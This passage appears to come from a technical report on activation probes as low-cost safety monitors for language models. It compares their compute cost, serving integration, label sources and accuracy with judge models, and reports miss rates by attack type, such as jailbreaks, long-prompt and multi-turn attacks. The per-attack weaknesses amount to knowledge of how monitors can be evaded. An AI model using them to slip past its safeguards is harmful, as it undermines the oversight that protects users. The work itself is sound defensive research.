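The first sum runs over all positions u in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. At a very high temperature, every position has equal weight, and at a very low one, only the highest score counts. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

For example, a harmful exchange might have just two positions, a harmless opening that scores −4 and a harmful passage that scores 4. The cross-entropy is 4.02 for the opening and 0.02 for the harmful passage. With equal weights, nearly all of the penalty comes from the opening, so training would raise the opening's score. With the new weights, the opening gets about 0.03% of the total weight and contributes about 0.001 to the penalty, so the probe can treat it as harmless with almost no penalty.

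In a harmless exchange with the same two scores, the weighting has the opposite effect. The position that scores 4 receives nearly all the weight and the penalty is about 4, so training sharply lowers that false high score. This suits a check that runs during generation, because a single alarm stops the answer.

When the protected model is running, the probe uses an EMA instead of the 16-token average because an EMA requires storing only one number rather than the last 16 scores. Both kinds of smoothing delay the alarm slightly. If the scores jump from −2 to 3 when harmful text begins, a 16-token average rises above zero after seven harmful tokens.

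Cunningham and colleagues tested each change on the attacks they had used to compare layers. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got through, and combining them worked best. Performance peaked at a window of around 16 tokens and fell with much longer ones. They also tried training the probe on the highest probability it had given so far in the exchange, which matches how a streaming check works. This probe did worse, possibly because only the highest-scoring position then affects the weights at each training step. Introducing this objective gradually also did worse than their method. All of these comparisons used attacks that people had written before the probe existed, so they don't measure how well each version would resist someone trying to beat it.

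A deployer can also change what triggers an alarm without retraining the probe. Li and Xue's system can stop an answer as soon as one score crosses the threshold, or wait until several scores have crossed it, either in a row or in total. It can also add up how far the scores exceed the threshold and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. Because a reasoning model may discuss a dangerous request before refusing it, the system can apply a higher threshold to the first tokens.

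### Where the labels come from

Experts can label the training data by hand, as cybersecurity specialists did for the short attacks in Kramár and colleagues' training set. The set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

A language model can also write and label the examples. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o for both. They discarded conversations that it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by telltale words such as "trivial", because a probe trained on them might learn the words instead of the concept. Some shortcuts remained, however. For example, the phrase "minor wound" sometimes lowered the probe's score even when the situation was serious.

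The third source is a judge. Li and Xue ran Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B over a collection of Chinese prompts and answers and trained their probe to reproduce its verdicts. Cunningham and colleagues used a judge fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 to label each exchange with a probability. These labels worked about as well as the yes-or-no labels from the process that generated their training data.

A company that already runs a judge can use it to label its own traffic as training data for the probe, without hiring experts. The judge needs to run only on the training examples, so the company can afford a larger one than it could run on all its traffic. But the probe also learns the judge's consistent mistakes. If the judge always accepts harmful requests phrased as fiction, the probe learns to accept them too. Random mistakes do less damage because they partly cancel out over many examples.

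The same problem affects testing. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B also labelled the test data behind Li and Xue's F1 of 0.941, so that figure measures how well the probe agrees with the judge. When the judge is wrong and the probe is right, the disagreement counts as the probe's error. Li and Xue therefore describe their probe as a low-compute substitute for the guard model, not as a more accurate moderator. McKenzie and colleagues likewise used one model, GPT-4o, to label both their training and test data, and they acknowledge that their probes may have learned the particular way GPT-4o applies the label "high-stakes". They compared some of GPT-4o's labels with human ones and found substantial agreement, sometimes more than the human annotators had with each other.

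### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret because each one usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network designed to separate those concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the autoencoder translates each activation vector into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any given token, and learns to reconstruct the original vector from them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single recognisable concept.

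A probe can use these features as its input instead of the raw activations. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one way to train such a probe, using 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts. The method puts the features on a common scale, drops those that are almost never active, and fits a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Someone could then inspect the few features with nonzero weights to see what the probe relies on.

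The limited evidence available favours probes on raw activations over probes on autoencoder features. *ObserverBench* (2026) compared the two on the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same data and threshold-setting method. On 1,301 inputs no longer than those the autoencoder was trained on, the raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.983 and the autoencoder-feature probe had 0.956. On the full test set, the raw-activation probe missed an average of 2.6 fewer attacks. *ObserverBench* limits this conclusion to one model, layer, task and way of selecting features, so another autoencoder might do better.

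Accuracy could plausibly fall because an autoencoder reconstructs the activations only approximately, and the probe cannot use whatever is lost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that, without careful training, features can collapse, duplicate one another or absorb one another. McKenzie and colleagues chose raw activations because earlier studies had reported that sparse autoencoders were unreliable for monitoring. A company that wants the most accurate probe should probably start with raw activations, and use features only if being able to inspect them is worth some loss of accuracy.

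### What a probe can explain

A successful probe predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Its success doesn't show that the model uses that information when it answers, or that the probe has found the property itself instead of something that usually accompanies it, such as the word "emergency". Researchers often call probing an interpretability method, but probes help us understand what happens inside a model only in this narrow sense.

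Some probes provide a little more detail about how they reached a verdict. An attention probe gives each token a score and a weight, which a reviewer can display over the text. McKenzie and colleagues used these scores and weights to examine a prompt about a signal jammer that their probe had classified as low-stakes. "Jammer" had a high score, but the probe gave more weight to the harmless-sounding words "research" and "purposes". Oldfield and colleagues' method can attribute a verdict to particular combinations of activations, but a reviewer would still need to work out what those activations represent.

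These details help a developer find faults in a probe, but they don't show why an exchange breaks a rule. A judge can name the rule and point to the sentence that breaks it, which helps moderators review alarms and users appeal refusals. The judge's explanation may not be the real basis for its verdict, especially if it writes the explanation after the label, as in *Protect*. A moderator can still check the explanation against the exchange and the policy, whereas a probe's score only flags the exchange for review.

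## What it costs to run, build and maintain a probe

A probe that runs inside the protected model adds so little computation that its share of the serving bill is hard to measure. Building it costs more, because engineers have to obtain labelled data, train the probe and connect it to the serving software. They also have to repeat part of this work for each new version of the protected model. A company with little traffic may never recover what it spent.

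### Counting the operations

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the d numbers in a token's activation vector, which takes about 2d operations per token, or 2Ld if it reads L layers. An MLP with h intermediate values computes h such sums, which takes about 2dh operations, ignoring the small final step that combines them. McKenzie and colleagues' version of a one-head attention probe computes one sum for the query and one for the value, which takes about 4d operations per token.

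The table applies these formulas to 2,000 tokens and a protected model with vectors of 4,096 numbers. The last row shows the eight-billion-parameter judge from the earlier example.

| Check | Operations per token | Operations for 2,000 tokens | Judge's operations ÷ probe's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,192 | 16 MFLOP | 2 million |
| Attention probe, one head, one layer | 16,384 | 33 MFLOP | 1 million |
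| Linear probe, 40 layers | 328,000 | 655 MFLOP | 49,000 |
| MLP with 1,024 intermediate values, one layer | 8.4 million | 17 GFLOP | 1,900 |
| Judge with 8 billion parameters | 16 billion | 32 TFLOP | 1 |

The MLP needs about 1,000 times as many operations as the linear probe on the same layer, but replacing the judge with either probe would remove more than 99.9% of the judge's computation. A developer can therefore choose between them on accuracy alone. The judge also has to process its instructions, a step that a probe doesn't need and the table doesn't count.

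Cunningham and colleagues do the same calculation for a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They get 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as a judge. They assume 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, but the released model has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, which raises the probe's figure to about 667,000. The small judge then needs 12,000 times as many operations as the probe instead of 21,000, which doesn't affect their conclusion that the computation a probe needs is effectively zero.

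Other published ratios range from thousands to billions, mostly because the probes and judges differ in design. Li and Xue's guard models used roughly 2,000 to 13,000 times as much computation as their MLP probe. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) reports that a guard model with four billion parameters needed about 760,000 times as many operations as a linear probe on one layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The formulas give 8 billion ÷ (2 × 5,120), or about 780,000.

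*NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) reports the largest ratios, for probes that detect users trying to extract private information from AI agents. The guard model Llama Guard 4 needed 260 to 370 million times as many operations as the probes, and a set of filters built on a 32-billion-parameter language model needed about 9 billion times as many. The probes read only one token per turn, while the judges read all the text. Raising an already high ratio adds little to the saving, because a company can't save more than the judge costs.

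### Measured delays

Operation counts leave out the time it takes to copy activations, start the probe's calculation and return its score to the serving software. Three studies measured some or all of that extra time.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, timed only the copying of activations, on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. Copying one layer's activations added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight. A forward pass for one request took about 26 milliseconds. The copied activations took up 4 to 41 mebibytes, depending on the length of the text. At two bytes per number, that is enough for roughly 600 to 6,000 tokens of one request. The server can free this memory once the probe has scored the tokens.

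Das and Fioretto also measured the probe's own delay, which was 0.055 milliseconds on a protected model with 7 billion parameters and 0.063 milliseconds on one with 32 billion. In conversations that the guardrail allowed, an agent took 6.031 seconds to respond without a guardrail, about the same with the probe, and 6.412 seconds with Llama Guard 4, which ran before the agent's model.

Li and Xue tested a probe that runs throughout the answer, and two of their figures seem to conflict. They report that their MLP probe, which has 8 megabytes of weights, added about 0.1 milliseconds to the end-to-end response time, but also that a single probe call takes up to 0.6 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. If the server called the probe at every token of a 1,000-token answer, the calls could take up to 600 milliseconds in total, as long as the slowest calls to the guard model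 that read the finished answer.

The 0.1 milliseconds is probably the delay after the last token, when only one check remains, rather than the total for all the calls. Li and Xue call the measurement "tail latency", which fits this reading. The probe used about 0.6 GFLOP per request, which corresponds to some 70 calls. If 0.1 milliseconds covered all 70, each would take 1.4 microseconds, but fetching 8 megabytes of weights from memory takes about 4 microseconds at 2 terabytes per second. If the figure is for a single call, the two figures are compatible, because a call can take 0.1 milliseconds in one test and still be under the limit of 0.6 milliseconds.

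Users would hardly notice either delay. In the earlier example, a model with eight billion parameters took 8 milliseconds to write each token, or 8 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Running the probe on every token would extend this by about 1% if each call took 0.1 milliseconds and by 7.5% if it took 0.6 milliseconds, with the delay spread evenly over the answer.

The operator might notice, however, because the chip may do no other work during a call. At the H100 rent of $2.39 an hour that Waibl and colleagues assumed, 600 milliseconds of chip time per answer costs about $400 per million answers. Only one judge in their table cost more per million prompts, although those prompts were short. The probe's arithmetic would cost about one cent per million answers, so nearly all of the 0.6 milliseconds must be software overhead, which good engineering can reduce or share. If one call scores the latest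 token of 32 users at once, the $400 falls to about $12.

Calling the probe less often also reduces overhead. Li and Xue found that checking every second token changed F1 by no more than one percentage point on their three datasets. Checking every fifth token lowered F1 by three to six points, and checking every hundredth left recall at 19% to 27%, because the probe skipped short unsafe passages. With an efficient hook, checking every fifth token saves too little to justify the loss in F1.

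A small judge can block a prompt faster than a probe can, because it can reject the prompt before the protected model has processed it. When Das and Fioretto protected a 32-billion-parameter model, the probe took 632 milliseconds to stop a prompt and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 took 549. With a 7-billion-parameter protected model, the probe took 90 milliseconds and Llama Guard 4 took 497.

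Blocked prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, so the probe's extra delay on them has little effect on its average. With the larger model, the probe was 82 milliseconds slower than the judge on a blocked prompt but 379 milliseconds faster on an allowed one. The judge would have the lower average delay only if more than 82% of prompts were blocked. A service under heavy automated attack might reach that level, and using the judge would also save the computation the protected model spends processing prompts that end up blocked.

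### When there are no activations to reuse

All these savings depend on native activations, the ones the protected model already computes while serving the user. Many companies use a model through an interface that returns only text, so they can't use a probe unless the provider runs it for them. The same applies to companies that use an open model through a hosting service that doesn't expose activations.

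Such a company can replay the text through a second model that it controls and run a probe on that model's activations. Guan and colleagues did this to check answers from a 14-billion-parameter model whose safety training had weakened after further fine-tuning. They passed its finished answers through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and substituted a refusal for each one the probe flagged. The average success rate of two kinds of jailbreak fell from 50% to 4%.

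Replay worked in that test, but it removed the probe's compute advantage. Reading one token with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 64 billion operations, more than twice as many as with the 14-billion-parameter model and eight times as many as with a four-billion-parameter guard model. The probe itself adds a negligible amount to the total. Guan and colleagues note that their 760,000-fold advantage applies only to native activations.

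The second model can stop at the layer the probe reads. McKenzie and colleagues' probe read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, so a replay would take about 39% of the computation of a full pass. That is still 54 billion operations per token, over three times as many as an eight-billion-parameter judge needs. Replaying through a much smaller model would take less computation, provided a probe on that model is accurate enough. Replay can also make sense if a company wants to run many checks, because any number of probes can share one pass, while a judge with a separate prompt for each policy has to process the exchange again each time.

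Checks on logs have the same problem, because the server normally discards activations after use. Storing one layer's activations for a 2,000-token exchange takes 16 megabytes at 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, about 2,000 times as much as the text. A million exchanges would take 16 terabytes. Storing only the probe's scores takes far less space, but a team that later trains a better probe can't use it on old exchanges without running them through the model again. A judge that runs in large batches is therefore often simpler for delayed checks.

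### Connecting the probe to the serving software

A probe usually gets its input through a hook, a piece of code that runs each time the model finishes a particular layer. Li and Xue attached one to layer 21 of their model in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. The hook passes the activations to the probe, updates a running score and signals the server to stop if the score meets the alarm rule.

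This is simple for one user on one chip, but production servers use several techniques that complicate it. They process many requests together, and requests join and leave the batch at different times. The hook therefore receives a table of activations with rows from different users and must keep a separate running score for each. If it assigns a row to the wrong user, it could stop a harmless answer and let a harmful one continue.

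With prompt caching, the server reuses the KV cache for long instructions or earlier turns of a conversation, so the model doesn't process those tokens again. The KV cache doesn't contain the activations that a typical probe reads, so the probe can't score the cached tokens. The server can solve this by saving the probe's running result with the cache, which takes one number for an exponential moving average and two per head for the attention probe described earlier. If the instructions are the same for everyone, the probe can skip them instead.

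Large models often run on several chips. If each chip holds some of the layers, a one-layer probe can run on the chip that holds its layer. A linear probe that reads every layer seems to require collecting all the activations in one place, but its score is a sum over layers:

score = b + w(1) · x(1) + w(2) · x(2) + … + w(L) · x(L)

Each chip can add up the terms for its own layers and pass on a single number per token. An MLP that reads every layer needs more communication, because each chip has to pass on h partial sums per token, one for each intermediate value.

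In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the protected model checks them all in one pass, keeping only those it accepts. The protected model also computes activations for the rejected tokens, and if the probe counts these, it can raise an alarm over text that no user will see. The server therefore has to reset the probe's running score to its value at the last accepted token.

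Serving software also often records the sequence of operations for a decoding step and replays it at every token, which avoids the delay of launching each operation separately. Ordinary Python code in a hook doesn't run during the replay, so engineers have to build the probe into the recorded sequence or turn replay off. Turning it off can slow the model far more than the probe's arithmetic would.

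Li and Xue timed their probe on a single A100, and Gao tested one and eight requests at a time. Their results show that the overhead can be very small, but a company whose model runs across many chips should measure the overhead on its own system.

### Labels, activations and training

The amount of labelled data varies widely between studies. Das and Fioretto used 80 conversations for one task, half of them for training. Guan and colleagues trained each probe on 20,000 exchanges, and Li and Xue used about 600,000 for their largest run. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about a quarter of their available exchanges because adding more didn't improve the probe.

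More training data may have helped Li and Xue's probe. An improved version reached an F1 of 0.950 when trained on 10,000 examples and 0.975 on the full 600,000. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because they used a smaller validation set for the first and reported the best of seven layers for the second.

The price of labels depends almost entirely on whether a model or a person provides them. At the cost Waibl and colleagues measured for short prompts, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B could label 600,000 examples for about $80 one at a time, or less than $3 in large batches. Human labels for the same examples would cost $600,000 at $1 each. A company that uses a judge to label its training data will still want human labels for testing, but it will need far fewer.

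The protected model then has to process all of the training text so the developers can collect its activations. Li and Xue limited each example to 1,024 tokens, so 600,000 examples contain at most 614 million tokens. Processing them with an eight-billion-parameter model takes under seven hours on a chip that sustains 400 TFLOP per second, and costs about $16 at the same rental rate. Storing one layer's activations would take up to 5 terabytes. A team that trains only a few probes may find it easier to recompute the activations than to keep them.

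Storing activations is more useful when a team wants to try many designs. For their automated search, Li and Xue stored activations from three layers for 12,000 examples, which cut the time per trial from about seven minutes to between one and three. They completed 177 trials overnight. To choose the alarm rule, they ran the probe once and recorded its score at every token. They then tested about 20,000 combinations of threshold, averaging method and stopping rule on the recorded scores in less than a minute, without a GPU.

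Fitting a linear probe to stored activations takes very little computation. Das and Fioretto needed 4.5 GFLOP to train their probe for the 32-billion-parameter model, less than an eight-billion-parameter judge uses to read one token. Training a sparse autoencoder for the 7-billion-parameter model took 4 million times as much computation as training a linear probe for it. The chip in the example could still do that in about 25 seconds, so at this scale training computation should not influence the choice between the two.

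Long prompts are the main exception. Kramár and colleagues found that training directly on them raised the cost of training more than tenfold for similar results. They attribute the increase to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Their training method goes through the full dataset 1,000 times, and they built their system to load the activations only once.

This arrangement fails when prompts are long, because the activations no longer fit in the chip's memory. As a rough example, if each token has 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, about 3,200 prompts of 1,000 tokens take up 26 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a typical H100. A hundred prompts of a million tokens take up 820 gigabytes, so the system has to move the activations in again on each of the 1,000 passes, a total of 820 terabytes for a simple probe.

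Teams incur the extra cost every time they train a probe. Kramár and colleagues trained probes from many random starting points because results varied considerably between runs, then kept the ones that did best on validation data. Their AlphaEvolve search added about 2,500 designs. Training on short prompts kept the cost of each run low.

### New models and new policies

A probe is trained on one model's activations, so a new version of the protected model usually needs a new probe. Das and Fioretto recommend retraining even after fine-tuning, because most of the probes they trained on a base model were less accurate on its instruction-tuned version. A judge reads text, so the team can keep using it without retraining, but should still check that it works on the new model's answers.

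Retraining a probe for a new model costs less than building the first one, because the team can reuse the prompts, their labels and much of the serving code. It still has to collect activations again, choose a layer, train the probe, set a new threshold and repeat the tests. If the new model writes noticeably different answers, the team should also generate and label new ones. A provider that serves five models has to do this for all five, even if one of them handles most of the traffic.

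New policies can also require new probes. Das and Fioretto trained a probe on general jailbreaks and tested it on attempts to extract private data from an insurance agent. Its accuracy did not exceed 65% at any layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the probes for two privacy tasks, one about insurance and one about scheduling, had almost nothing in common, with weights pointing in nearly perpendicular directions at every layer. A company can often adapt a prompted judge to a new rule by editing its instructions, but it may have to collect new examples to train a probe.

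Combining existing probes may reduce this work. Das and Fioretto trained a separate probe for each type of private information, then added together the probes for the types the agent had to protect. The combined probe reached over 93.5% accuracy in most of the later layers of a 32-billion-parameter model, and 98.2% in the best one. If this works for other policies, a team could build a library of small probes and choose from it as the rules change. A hundred linear probes on the same layer need only 1.6 GFLOP for 2,000 tokens, a tenth of what the single MLP in the earlier table uses.

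### Break-even volume

A probe saves money if the judge calls it replaces cost more than building and maintaining it. Suppose a company spends F to build the probe and spreads that cost over T months, spends R on retraining every m months, and saves s on each exchange. The saving s is the judge's cost per exchange minus the probe's. The company breaks even at:

exchanges per month = (F ÷ T + R ÷ m) ÷ s

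The following figures are assumptions for illustration. Building the probe takes three months of an engineer's time at $20,000 a month, plus $12,000 for labels and computing, so F is $72,000. The company spreads this over 24 months, at $3,000 a month. A new version of the protected model arrives every four months, and retraining the probe for each version costs $12,000, which adds $3,000 a month for maintenance.

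The table divides this $6,000 by the prices Waibl and colleagues measured, treating the probe's running cost as zero.

| Judge the probe replaces | Judge's cost per million prompts | Break-even prompts per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $490 | 12 million |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, one prompt at a time | $129 | 47 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | $64 | 94 million |
| Ministral 3B | $29 | 207 million |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, large batches | $4 | 1.5 billion |

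The break-even volume varies by a factor of more than 100, depending on the type of judge and how the company runs it. These prices are for short prompts. If a company's exchanges take ten times as much computation to judge, the break-even volume falls to about a tenth.

A company with light traffic pays for idle hardware, so the price per prompt is misleading. If it rents one H100 for its judge at about $1,720 a month, switching the judge off saves at most that amount, whether the judge checks 10,000 prompts a day or 400,000. Under these assumptions, the probe has to replace at least four rented chips to recover its cost.

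Maintenance can cost more than the original build. If the company supports five models and retrains each model's probe every four months, the monthly cost rises from $6,000 to $18,000. The company then needs to screen 140 million prompts a month across all five models for the probes to break even with Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B running one prompt at a time.

The probe's running cost also matters when the judge is cheap. At the $12 per million answers calculated earlier for Li and Xue's slowest calls in a batch of 32, the probe would cost more to run than a judge that costs $4 per million, so no volume of traffic would recover the cost of building it. If the company keeps the judge for a share e of its traffic, as in a cascade, it saves (1 − e) times the judge's cost per exchange, minus the probe's cost per exchange.

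For a large provider handling a billion exchanges a month, replacing a judge that costs $129 per million exchanges would save $129,000 a month, over 20 times the assumed cost of the probe. A smaller company might still build a probe to reduce delay, since the $4 price for a judge applies only to checks that can wait.

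## How accurate probes and judges are on the same data

Four studies have tested probes and judges on the same texts. In each, the best judge was more accurate overall than the best probe. The probes still beat several smaller or less specialised judges and did better on some kinds of attack.

| Study | What the checks look for | Measure | Best judge | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Weighted error (lower is better) | 2.04% | 2.38% |
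| Guan and colleagues | Unsafe answers | AUROC | 0.996 | 0.982 |
| Li and Xue | Unsafe answers | F1 | about 0.85 | 0.795 |
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | TPR at an FPR of 1% | 55% | 43% |

### What the studies compared

Kramár and colleagues used probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to check the prompts sent to it. Their judges were Flash itself, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all given the same detection prompt. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless security questions, and ordinary user traffic counted as harmless. Every test set differed from the training data in some way. For example, the ordinary short test prompts were all about coding and came from a different Google product.

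Guan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write answers, then compared four probes on its activations with two much smaller judges. One judge was Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a guard model used as released. The other was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of prompts and answers that also supplied the probes' training data. They relied on a language model as an automated safety judge in their experiments and checked a sample of its judgements by hand.

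Li and Xue compared their probe with two guard models on their 1,000 human-labeled BeaverTails exchanges, half of which were unsafe. The probe had been trained on verdicts that one of the guard models, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, gave on Chinese text. The other, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, checks answers as they appear. The answers came from the dataset, so the probe read the activations of a model processing text it had not written.

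McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on about 6,500 texts from six outside datasets, including medical notes and posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled all the texts, and half were high-stakes. The judges were Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some were prompted, and others were fine-tuned on the same synthetic conversations as the probes.

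The two best probes, which read activations from Llama-3.3-70B, had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They scored higher than all the one-billion-parameter judges and both the prompted and the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B. The prompted Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B scored higher than the probes. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower than the probes when prompted but higher after fine-tuning, so how a judge compares with the probes can depend on whether it is prompted or fine-tuned, as well as on its size.

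### How error weights change the ranking

Kramár and colleagues measured nine error rates for each check and combined them into one figure:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) ÷ Σ weight

According to the paper, false alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2.

The published totals match the published error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 2, one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary short prompts counts as much as 25 extra points of misses on a set of attacks, compared with 10 points under the stated weight.

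The table shows the published errors, the same errors recalculated with the stated weights, and the results of an alternative weighting from the paper's appendix. The alternative weighting counts missed attacks a fifth as heavily, with each probe's threshold reset to match.

| Check | Published error | Recalculated with the stated weights | Misses count a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 3.1% | 1.32% |
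| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 4.2% | 0.94% |
| Ten-token-window probe, MultiMax rule | 2.50% | 3.6% | 0.95% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53% | 4.2% | 0.96% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 2.64% | 4.2% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 6.7% | 1.78% |
| Linear probe, mean score | 6.18% | 12.3% | 1.63% |

Flash has the lowest error whether a missed attack has a weight of 2 or 5. Pro misses more attacks than Flash, so its error rises above the MultiMax probe's when the weight is 5.

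When misses are given less weight, the selected probe does better than both large judges, because developers can reset its threshold to suit the new weights, while the yes-or-no judges have no threshold to reset. At its original threshold, the probe would still have done worse than Flash. The new threshold cut its false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.7% to 0.2% but raised the share of short attacks it missed from 9% to 17%.

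At the bottom of the table, the alternative weighting also ranks the mean linear probe above Flash-Lite, even though the probe, at its new threshold, misses every long attack and 89% of known jailbreaks. A company that copied this weighting could end up with a check that rarely interrupts users but stops few attacks.

According to the paper's text, the MultiMax probe "outperforms all LLMs", but its error in the main table is 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro. The fourth version still contains both the sentence and the figures. The claim is also false under the alternative weighting, where Pro is ahead by 0.01 points.

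The leading checks differ by small numbers of prompts. Of the 812 ordinary long prompts in the test, the selected probe flagged ten and Flash flagged six. Because of the weight of 50, that difference of four accounts for more than a third of the gap between their published totals. Kramár and colleagues also report overlapping confidence intervals for most of the systems they plotted. Their results indicate that the best probes are close to Flash and Pro, but don't establish a firm ranking within that group.

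### False alarms at a fixed threshold

Guan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.982 for the best probe and 0.996 for Qwen3Guard. This means that a random harmless answer scores higher than a random harmful one 1.8% of the time with the probe and 0.4% of the time with the judge. The difference is larger at the low false-positive rates that a deployed guardrail needs.

The researchers set each threshold on separate calibration data, aiming for a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, then measured the actual rates on the test answers. The last three columns of the table show results from a second test, in which the checks scored each answer as it unfolded, using thresholds set for that purpose.

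| Check | AUROC | TPR at the 1% target | Actual FPR | TPR during generation | FPR during generation | Median position of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |
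| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 57.5% | 16.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3% |

On complete answers, the rolling probe and the fine-tuned judge caught the same share of harmful cases, but the probe wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless answers, compared with 0.2% for the judge. Thresholds meant to give a 1% false-positive rate gave 3.9% for the mean probe and 2.1% for Qwen3Guard, so a company can't assume that a threshold set on one dataset will give the same rate on another.

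Li and Xue's results show that tuning a probe's threshold can improve its score without making it usable. At the default threshold, 93% of their probe's alarms were correct, but it caught only 35% of the unsafe exchanges, for an F1 of 0.50. When the threshold was tuned to maximise F1, the probe caught 79% of the unsafe exchanges, and the share of correct alarms fell to 80%.

Since the test contained 500 safe exchanges, these figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 3% to about 20%. F1 still improved because the probe caught more of the unsafe exchanges, which made up half of the test data. In real traffic, where harmful exchanges are rare, nearly all the alarms at the tuned threshold would be false. To refuse few harmless exchanges, a company would have to stay close to the default threshold, where the probe misses about two thirds of unsafe exchanges.

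McKenzie and colleagues' probes did worse than the prompted Llama-3.1-8B at a false-positive rate of 1%. They caught a much larger share of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, but that range is suitable only for a first screen.

### Verdicts on unfinished answers

The fine-tuned judge did almost as well as Qwen3Guard on complete answers but much worse during generation, when it caught only 57.5% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 16.3% of safe ones. This fits the earlier finding that guard models trained on finished answers do worse on unfinished ones.

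The rolling probe, which flags an answer when the average score over a short run of tokens is high, had the lowest false-positive rate during generation of all six checks. It would raise 17 false alarms in a thousand safe answers, compared with 58 for Qwen3Guard. However, Qwen3Guard caught slightly more harmful answers and usually raised the alarm sooner. In a 500-token answer, its median first alarm would come at about token 17, compared with token 72 for the rolling probe.

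These results don't show which of the two is better, because the checks ran at different FPRs. With a higher threshold, Qwen3Guard would raise fewer false alarms and might still catch as many harmful answers as the rolling probe. To find out, Guan and colleagues would have to compare the two checks' TPRs at the same FPR. They also point out that an early alarm doesn't necessarily come before the harmful content. Alarm timing is measured as a share of the answer's length, and an answer can be harmful from its first sentence.

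Li and Xue's probe stopped about 92% of unsafe answers within the first fifth of their tokens on the Chinese data it was designed for. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B labelled which answers were unsafe, so this figure measures how early the probe predicts the guard model's label. Most of the remaining answers used disguised spelling or wording, and their unsafe content became clear only near the end.

### Long prompts, conversations and jailbreaks

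A single score can hide large differences between types of attack, so the next table gives Kramár and colleagues' results for each test set. It shows the false positive rate for harmless prompts and the share of attacks missed.

| Test set | Flash | Pro | Flash-Lite | Selected probe | Mean linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
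| Harmless: short security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Harmless: ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Harmless: security conversations | 19.7% | 13.1% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Attacks: short | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks: hidden in long prompts | 6.1% | 13.4% | 55.4% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks: spread over several turns | 13.5% | 20.9% | 27.4% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
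| Attacks: known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks: rewritten as narratives | 20.7% | 33.9% | 41.8% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

Even the mean linear probe did slightly better than Pro on short attacks, so a company that tested only short prompts could miss the probe's near-total failure on long ones.

Judges also missed long attacks. Flash-Lite missed more than half of them, and Flash missed twice as many as the selected probe. Adding long prompts to the training data cut an ordinary attention probe's miss rate from 88% to 1.3%, but made training cost 22 times as much.

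The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, while Flash missed about half as many. The training set contained few such attacks, so a larger and more varied set might have helped. A linear probe with an exponential moving average missed 5% of these attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. The published percentages suggest that the test had only 61 harmless conversations, so the difference between Flash and the selected probe on this set is 12 false alarms versus 7.

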